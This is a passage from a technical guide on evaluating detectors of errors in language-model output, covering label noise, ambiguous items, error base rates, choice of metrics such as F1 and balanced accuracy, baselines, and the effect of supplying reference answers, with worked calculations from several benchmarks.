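If two detectors have true accuracies *a₁* and *a₂*, and a fraction *e* of the labels is wrong, the measured gap between their scores is (*a₁* − *a₂*)(1 − 2*e*). With the 6.7% of wrong labels that Seo and colleagues found, the measured gap is 0.866 times the true gap.

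| True accuracy | Measured accuracy when 6.7% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| 100% | 93.3% |
| 90% | 84.6% |
| 80% | 76.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% |

A ten-point lead shrinks to 8.7 points. Detecting the smaller lead equally reliably takes about a third more items, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the lead (1/0.866² ≈ 1.33).

Wrong labels can lower measured recall far more when few responses contain errors. If 50 of 1,000 responses contain an error, flipping 6.7% of the labels leaves about 47 correct "error" labels and creates about 64 false ones. A perfect detector would then have a measured recall of 42%.

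Random label errors shrink the differences between detectors' scores but don't reverse them, except by chance in a small set. Real label errors can reverse a ranking, because annotators and detectors may find the same items difficult. For example, suppose two detectors are both right on 85% of the correctly labelled items. On the 6.7% of items with wrong labels, detector A is right 90% of the time, while detector B usually repeats the annotators' mistake and is right only 20% of the time.

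| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 85.3% | 80.6% |
| Measured accuracy | 80.0% | 84.7% |

The better detector scores lower because it finds errors that the annotators missed.

### Experiments with deliberately spoiled labels

Chen and colleagues tested several kinds of label noise on TRIVIA+, their set of answers based on retrieved documents. They corrupted 15% of the test labels in three ways. The first flipped labels at random. The second replaced final labels with dissenting votes from particular annotators, to imitate poorly trained staff. The third used dissenting votes chosen at random, to imitate poor quality control. They also tried labels written entirely by a language model, only 74.9% of which were correct.

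The table gives the accuracy of a model judge, the same judge with three worked examples in its prompt, and SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with other model-generated answers to the same question.

| Test labels | Plain judge | Judge with examples | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 74.9% | 73.8% | 75.7% |
| Random flips | 66.4% | 65.6% | 57.8% |
| Votes of particular dissenting annotators | 72.4% | 71.6% | 71.0% |
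| Dissenting votes chosen at random | 70.7% | 68.4% | 69.2% |
| Labels from a language model | Not reported | 93.0% | 74.7% |

For random flips, the formula predicts 67.4% for the plain judge and 66.7% for the judge with examples, each about one point above the measured value. It predicts 68.0% for SelfCheckGPT, which did much worse, possibly because Chen and colleagues chose its threshold for flagging an answer to maximise F1.

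Dissenting human votes did less damage than random flips. Annotators tend to disagree on hard items, where detectors are also unreliable. If a detector is right half the time on a group of items, flipping those items' labels doesn't change its expected score, as the last row of the earlier table shows.

The labels from a language model were the most misleading. They raised the measured accuracy of the judge with examples by 19 points and turned its slight disadvantage against SelfCheckGPT into a very large lead. These labels seem to be the plain judge's own verdicts, so the judge with examples, which is very similar, agreed with them.

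Noisy training labels had a smaller effect. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a detector on noisy labels and tested it on clean ones, its F1 fell from 66.3 to between 63.1 and 64.3. The performance of detectors that only had a few examples in their prompts hardly changed.

### What to do with ambiguous items

Deleting ambiguous items gives the fairest main score. A test counts each label as the truth, but when both answers are defensible, neither a yes nor a no is wrong. Land and Bikel say that such items may still be useful for training, where the noise averages out over many examples.

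Removing ambiguous items makes the benchmark less like ordinary use, where responses contain loose wording, surnames without first names and rounded figures. Suppose 9.1% of the full set is ambiguous and a detector is right on 86% of the clear items. Its accuracy on the full set could be from 78% to 87%, depending on which label each ambiguous item gets. Publishing only the 86% hides this uncertainty from users who will meet ambiguous cases.

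Deletion also removes some kinds of material more than others. Seo and colleagues set aside 14 of 100 items from ExpertQA, a collection of expert questions with model-written answers, but only 1 of 90 from SciFact, a set of scientific claims. Their earlier filter was more uneven. In a trial on 100 statements from each dataset, it discarded 6 from Reveal, which contains reasoning steps, and 85 from RAGTruth. Most of the remaining RAGTruth sentences make sense in isolation, but sentences in the middle of a real response often don't.

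Labelling whole responses avoids much of that loss, because the context usually makes clear what "it" and "they" refer to. Some ambiguity remains, and ReaLMistake removed the 3.8% of cases that were undecidable or outside its criteria. Publishing such cases as a separate set is usually better, as long as nobody scores detectors against their old labels.

A separate set of ambiguous statements can show how strict a detector is. On GRAYFACTS, o1 called 87% of the contextually ambiguous statements supported when its prompt contained only instructions, and 60% when the prompt also contained nine worked examples. For linguistically ambiguous statements, the share fell from 81% to 55%. A user who wants every doubtful claim flagged would prefer the prompt with examples, though neither result is better in itself. The difference also shows how much a prompt can change a detector's verdicts when the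 rules allow more than one.

Another option is to keep several annotators' labels for each ambiguous item, though Kamoi and colleagues describe problems with representativeness, scoring and cost. Splitting the credit by vote would partly solve the scoring problem. If six of ten annotators see an error, a detector could earn 0.6 points for flagging the response and 0.4 for passing it. But ten votes give only a rough estimate of those values, with a 95% margin of error of about 30 percentage points. Collecting ten labels for each of 159 items would also take 159 hours at ReaLMistake's six minutes per response, compared with 90 hours for all of ReaLMistake.

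Divided votes don't prove that an item is ambiguous. If a response contains a subtle mistake that only four of ten people notice, the other six are wrong, and a detector that marks the response correct shouldn't earn 0.6 points for agreeing with them. Someone therefore has to confirm that both labels are defensible before the benchmark scores detectors against the split vote.

The builder can reasonably start by correcting the wrong labels, then add a rule wherever a short one resolves an ambiguity, and finally move the remaining ambiguous items to a separate set. If a new rule changes what the response model should have done, the builder has to collect a new response, because the old one followed different instructions. Publishing the ranking of detectors both with and without the ambiguous items lets readers see whether a detector's rank depends on them.

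## Choosing the share of errors, the scores and the baselines

Even if every reference label is right, a detector's scores depend on how many of the responses contain an error. For an error share *p*, recall *R* and false-positive rate *F*:

precision = *Rp* / (*Rp* + *F*(1 − *p*))

The term *F*(1 − *p*) is the share of responses that are false alarms, and it grows as errors become rarer. The table shows the results for a detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% on 1,000 responses.

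| Error share | Errors flagged | Sound responses flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 558 | 19 | 97% | 0.93 |
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 82% | 0.86 |
| 5% | 45 | 48 | 49% | 0.63 |
| 1.7% | 15 | 49 | 24% | 0.38 |

The detector is equally good in every row. When 62% of responses contain errors, roughly the share among GPT-4's responses in ReaLMistake, a user can trust nearly every flag, but when only 1.7% do, about three in four flags are false alarms.

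### How widely error shares vary

The 1.7% comes from real peer reviews. In *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), two experts compared 1,161 reviews from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2024 with the papers under review and found 20 reviews with a claim that the paper contradicted or did not support. This share shows how rare errors can be in ordinary text, but it doesn't estimate how often models make errors, because people wrote these reviews.

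Lin and colleagues also built a much larger set by having a model insert errors into reviews. One of their detectors, a version of Qwen3-32B trained on such errors, had a precision of 87% on errors inserted into reviews from a conference it had not trained on. On the real reviews, 20 of its 272 flags (7%) were right.

Most of this drop comes from the smaller share of real reviews that contain errors. The published scores imply that about half of the reviews in the inserted set contained an error, and that the false-positive rate there was about 13%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision on the real reviews would have been about 10%. The rest of the drop comes from the false-positive rate, which rose to 22% on the real reviews.

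| Detector on the real reviews | Errors found, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on inserted errors | 20 | 252 | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 5% |

Lin and colleagues treat recall as the main measure and suggest using the trained Qwen3-32B as a first screen. That is reasonable if a person or a stronger model then checks the 272 flagged reviews, since the screen removes about three quarters of the reading. A conference that wanted to act on the flags directly would need precision closer to Claude's.

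Error shares can also differ greatly between subjects, even for the same response models. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) had four small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) answer 50 questions from each of three existing sets. Six detection methods then scored each response and flagged it if the score passed a threshold. The last column gives the average F1 of the six methods when Cherif set the threshold on either of the first two sets.

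| Question set | Error share | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (questions that people often get wrong) | 93% | 0.85 |
| Natural Questions (real Google searches) | 74% | 0.82 |
| ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice school science) | 2.5% | 0.06 |

Cherif set each threshold to maximise F1. When most responses are wrong, flagging nearly everything gives the best F1, and the same threshold then produces mostly false alarms on ARC-Challenge. The labels seem to come from automatic matching against reference answers, so error shares may differ partly because the matching works better on some kinds of question than on others.

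Training data can have the same effect as a threshold. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) tested a small detector trained on examples that contained an error 96% of the time. It had the highest sentence-level F1 of seven methods (0.906) on a set of short summaries, 91% of which were faulty, and the lowest (0.092) on the summaries in RAGTruth, where errors are rare. Huang and Lane attribute both results to the detector flagging almost everything.

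### The F1 of a constant answer

A detector that answers "error" every time needs no model, and F1 can make it look good. It finds every error, so its recall is 1. Its flags are right as often as responses contain errors, so its precision is *p*. Therefore:

F1 = 2 × *p* × 1 / (*p* + 1) = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

Kamoi and colleagues compare their models with a weaker baseline, which flags each response at random with probability *p*. Its precision, recall and F1 all equal *p*. More generally, flagging at random with probability *q* gives an F1 of 2*pq* / (*p* + *q*). This rises with *q*, so among detectors that ignore the response, the one that flags everything has the highest F1.

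The next table applies the formula to ReaLMistake. The "always 'error'" column is a calculation from the published error shares, not a result from the paper. F1 is out of 100.

| Response model and task | Error share | Always "error" | Best of 12 models | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, mathematics | 62.1% | 76.6 | 70.9 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4, claims against evidence | 62.9% | 77.2 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
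| GPT-4, answerability | 62.1% | 76.6 | 69.8 | 90.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, mathematics | 80.0% | 88.9 | 90.8 | 98.3 |
| Llama 2 70B, claims against evidence | 80.6% | 89.3 | 81.8 | 100.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, answerability | 81.2% | 89.6 | 77.4 | 100.0 |

The constant answer scores higher than every model on GPT-4's responses. On Llama 2's responses, only the January 2024 version of GPT-4 beats it, and only on mathematics. Several models that compare well with the random baseline therefore score lower than a detector that gives the same answer every time without reading the response.

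The same happens in HalluScan. A detector that always answered "error" would have an F1 of 0.96 on TruthfulQA and 0.85 on Natural Questions, while the six methods averaged 0.85 and 0.82.

The models still have some value. On GPT-4's mathematics responses, the January 2024 GPT-4 found 59.5% of the errors with a precision of 88.9%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 12%. The constant answer has a false-positive rate of 100%, but F1 doesn't count the sound responses that a model correctly passes.

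Ranking real models by F1 can also put the wrong one first. On the claim-checking task, Llama 2 70B has the highest F1 on GPT-4's responses, even though it flagged most responses whether or not they contained errors. Its false-positive rate works out at about 85%, slightly above its recall.

### ReaLMistake's detectors in 2024

Kamoi and colleagues tested seven openly available models and five closed ones. When the January 2024 GPT-4 judged the older GPT-4's responses, its precision was between 88% and 95% on the three tasks, but its recall was only 12% to 60%. Its recall was higher on Llama 2's responses, at 55% to 87%. Across all twelve models, those rated higher on a public leaderboard based on people's votes tended to have higher precision and lower recall on GPT-4's responses.

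Small changes to the prompt had a large effect on recall. Each model received four prompts, which combined two wordings with two orders for the options "error" and "no error".

| Change to the prompt | Average change in recall | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Listing "error" first, with the wording "detect errors" | +16.0 points | 21.7 |
| Listing "error" first, with the wording "evaluate whether the response is valid" | +27.2 points | 23.9 |
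| Asking to "detect errors" instead of to evaluate validity | +16.9 points | 20.3 |

The standard deviations are about as large as the averages, so the effect differed greatly between models and tasks. It was very small for the strongest models, which most needed higher recall, and it did not consistently change precision.

Kamoi and colleagues also found that three common ways of improving a model's judgments did not improve detection. They tried combining five answers from the same model, taking a majority vote among several models, and adding checking steps written by a person.

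Among the explanations they read by hand, those from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were fairly good but contained mistakes, especially on mathematics. The openly available models often gave faulty reasons for their verdicts on error-free responses, which helps explain their low precision.

These scores are now out of date, but testing several prompt wordings is still useful, because a builder who tests only one cannot tell how much a detector's recall depends on the wording.

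### F1, macro F1 and balanced accuracy

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of recall and the share of sound responses that a detector passes:

balanced accuracy = (*R* + 1 − *F*) / 2

A detector that always gives the same answer scores exactly 0.5 on balanced accuracy, whatever the share of errors. Macro F1, which Seo and colleagues used for their fact-checking audit, averages the F1 for "error" with the F1 for "no error". A detector that always answers "error" gets an F1 of zero for "no error".

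Yeadon and colleagues' 2026 results show how much the choice matters. They ran eight models on their 237 physics solutions, about 45% of which contain an error. The table shows how five of the models did without access to the correct answer. F1 and macro F1 are calculated from the published rates.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | Macro F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
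| Fable 5 | 73% | 4% | 0.819 | 0.849 | 0.844 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 18% | 0.776 | 0.796 | 0.795 |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 16% | 0.526 | 0.624 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 46% | 0.591 | 0.591 | 0.595 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97% | 92% | 0.633 | 0.387 | 0.525 |
| Always "error" | 100% | 100% | 0.626 | 0.313 | 0.500 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged 94.5% of the solutions. It would rank first by recall and third in this table by F1, ahead of Grok 4.3 and Llama 3.3 70B. It ranks last of the five models by both balanced accuracy and macro F1, which is the correct placement because its verdicts hardly depend on whether the solution contains an error.

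Balanced accuracy has its own weakness, which is that when errors are rare, two models can have similar scores even if one raises far more false alarms. On the real peer reviews, Claude Opus 4.7 scores 0.92 with 3 false alarms, and the trained Qwen3-32B scores 0.89 with 252. Balanced accuracy falls by the same amount whether the false-positive rate rises by one percentage point or recall falls by one point. With 1,141 sound reviews and 20 faulty ones, that rise in the false-positive rate means about 11 more false alarms, while that fall in recall means 0.2 more missed errors.

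Macro F1 separates the two detectors clearly, at 0.92 and 0.51. But a detector that passes every review would score 0.50, so the trained Qwen3-32B scores only 0.01 higher than that even though it finds all 20 errors. Macro F1 also changes with the share of errors, as F1 does.

Which of two detectors is better depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm, so no single score can settle the comparison. Claude missed three errors that Qwen3-32B found, but Qwen3-32B raised 249 more false alarms. Qwen3-32B is therefore the better choice only if one missed error is more harmful than 83 false alarms.

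The main results should be recall and the false-positive rate, with the counts behind them. Readers can calculate the other scores from these two rates and the error share, and can decide for themselves how heavily to weigh missed errors against false alarms. If a leaderboard needs one number, balanced accuracy is a better default than F1, because a detector cannot raise it by flagging everything.

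### Balanced classes or realistic frequency

A benchmark builder has to choose between a set with many errors and one with a realistic number. Suppose the budget covers 1,000 labeled responses, and the detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. With 500 faulty and 500 sound responses, the 95% margin of error is about 2.6 points for recall and 1.9 points for the false-positive rate. With 17 faulty and 983 sound responses, the margin for recall grows to about 14 points, while the margin for the false-positive rate shrinks only to 1.4 points.

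HalluScan shows how unreliable scores become when errors are very rare. Three of its four models made no errors on ARC-Challenge, so all five errors came from SmolLM2-1.7B. One detection method, which compares five answers to the same question, had an AUROC of 0.93 on the four models' pooled responses. AUROC is the probability that a faulty response gets a higher error score than a sound one, and 0.5 is chance. On SmolLM2's responses alone, the method's AUROC was 0.78. Part of the pooled score probably came from distinguishing SmolLM2's style from the other models'.

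An even split is not always best. If errors are rare in the intended use, precision depends heavily on the false-positive rate, so the benchmark needs enough sound responses to measure that rate precisely. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of 500 sound responses, its true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 7%. With an error share of 1.7% and a known recall of 90%, its precision could be anywhere from about 18% to 33%. Measuring the false-positive rate on 5,000 sound responses would narrow the range for precision to about 22% to 26%.

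The conflict mostly disappears if the builder doesn't try to read precision directly off the benchmark:

1. Estimate the error share from a random sample of the intended use.
2. Measure the false-positive rate on the sound responses in that sample, keeping all of them.
3. Measure recall on the errors in the sample, and report recall on any extra errors separately.
4. Use the formula to give precision at the estimated error share and at a few others, such as 1%, 5% and 20%.

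The calculation assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same when the error share changes. This is plausible if the builder changes only the number of faulty and sound responses, but less so if the extra errors come from harder tasks, because the sound responses to those tasks may also be harder to judge. The trained Qwen3-32B had a false-positive rate of about 13% on one set of reviews and 22% on another, so it is worth taking the sound responses from the intended use.

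A threshold that maximises F1 on a set with many errors will flag far too much when errors are rare, as it did in HalluScan. Developers should set the threshold on separate data with a realistic share of errors, or set it to give the highest false-positive rate they can accept.

### Giving detectors the correct answer

A benchmark for reasoning usually comes with reference answers, which can be given to the detector. Yeadon and colleagues tested how this affects the detector's judgments. The eight models judged each physics solution without the answer, then with an answer that the prompt called unverified, and then with one it called correct. The last prompt also warned that a correct final answer does not guarantee sound reasoning.

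Average balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 without the answer to 0.712 with the unverified answer and 0.796 with the certified answer. The table breaks down the effect of the certified answer.

| Average of eight models | No answer | Certified answer |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty solutions flagged | 61.9% | 83.6% |
| Sound solutions passed | 65.5% | 75.7% |
| Faulty solutions flagged at exactly the first wrong step | 26.1% | 37.9% |
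| Balanced accuracy, all solutions | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| Balanced accuracy, only solutions with a right answer | 0.586 | 0.597 |

The gain in recall came from solutions with a wrong final answer, where recall rose by an average of 30 percentage points. On the 24 solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, recall fell by 8 points, with a 95% confidence interval for the change from −20 to +3. With so few solutions, either a decline or a slight gain is possible, but there is no sign of the large improvement seen on solutions with a wrong answer.

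A detector that has the certified answer can find most errors without following the argument, because a solution with a different final answer must contain a mistake. A program that only compared final answers would flag 83 of the 107 faulty solutions and pass all 130 sound ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.888. That is well above the eight models' average with the same information, although the program would miss all 24 solutions with a right answer and faulty reasoning.

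Giving detectors the certified answer also hides differences between them. Without it, Fable 5 had a balanced accuracy of 0.844 and the much smaller Qwen3-32B only 0.528, close to chance. With it, Fable 5 flagged 98.8% of the solutions with a wrong final answer and Qwen3-32B flagged 96.2%.

In a further test, the models reconsidered their verdicts after seeing the certified answer. They flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions that they had previously passed, but only 18.0% of the right-answer solutions with faulty reasoning.

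A detector should therefore receive only what its users will have. Giving it the correct answers is realistic if it will help teachers mark homework, but someone who asks a model an open question usually has no answer to check against. A builder who supplies answers should also report the score of a program that only compares each solution's final answer with the supplied one, and should report recall separately for flawed solutions that reach the right final answer.

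### Which baselines to report

The builder should report two constant baselines, one that always answers "error" and one that always answers "no error". They take no effort to add, and each shows how a different score can mislead. Always answering "error" gives a high F1 when most responses are faulty, and always answering "no error" gives a high accuracy when few are. On the real peer reviews, a detector that always answered "no error" would be 98.3% accurate.

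The most informative random baseline flags as many responses as the detector under test. On average, its recall equals the share of responses it flags. DeepSeek V4 Flash found 97.2% of the faulty physics solutions, but random flagging at the same rate would have found 94.5%.

The simple prompt is a baseline for more elaborate detectors. The builder gives the same model the task, the response and the definition of an error, and asks for a verdict. Without this baseline, a reader cannot tell whether a good score comes from the new method or from the model. For example, training Qwen3-32B on inserted errors raised its recall on the real peer reviews from 95% to 100%, a difference of one error. It also lowered the false-positive rate from 29.5% to 22.1%, which is stronger evidence that the training helped. Since wording and option order can change recall by 15 points or more, the builder should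 run several versions of the prompt and publish the range.

The human baseline shows how much room for improvement is left. Its false-positive rate matters as much as its recall. The people tested should not have helped set the reference labels, and they should have the same information as the detector. If they can search the web and the detector cannot, the comparison measures access to facts as well as skill.
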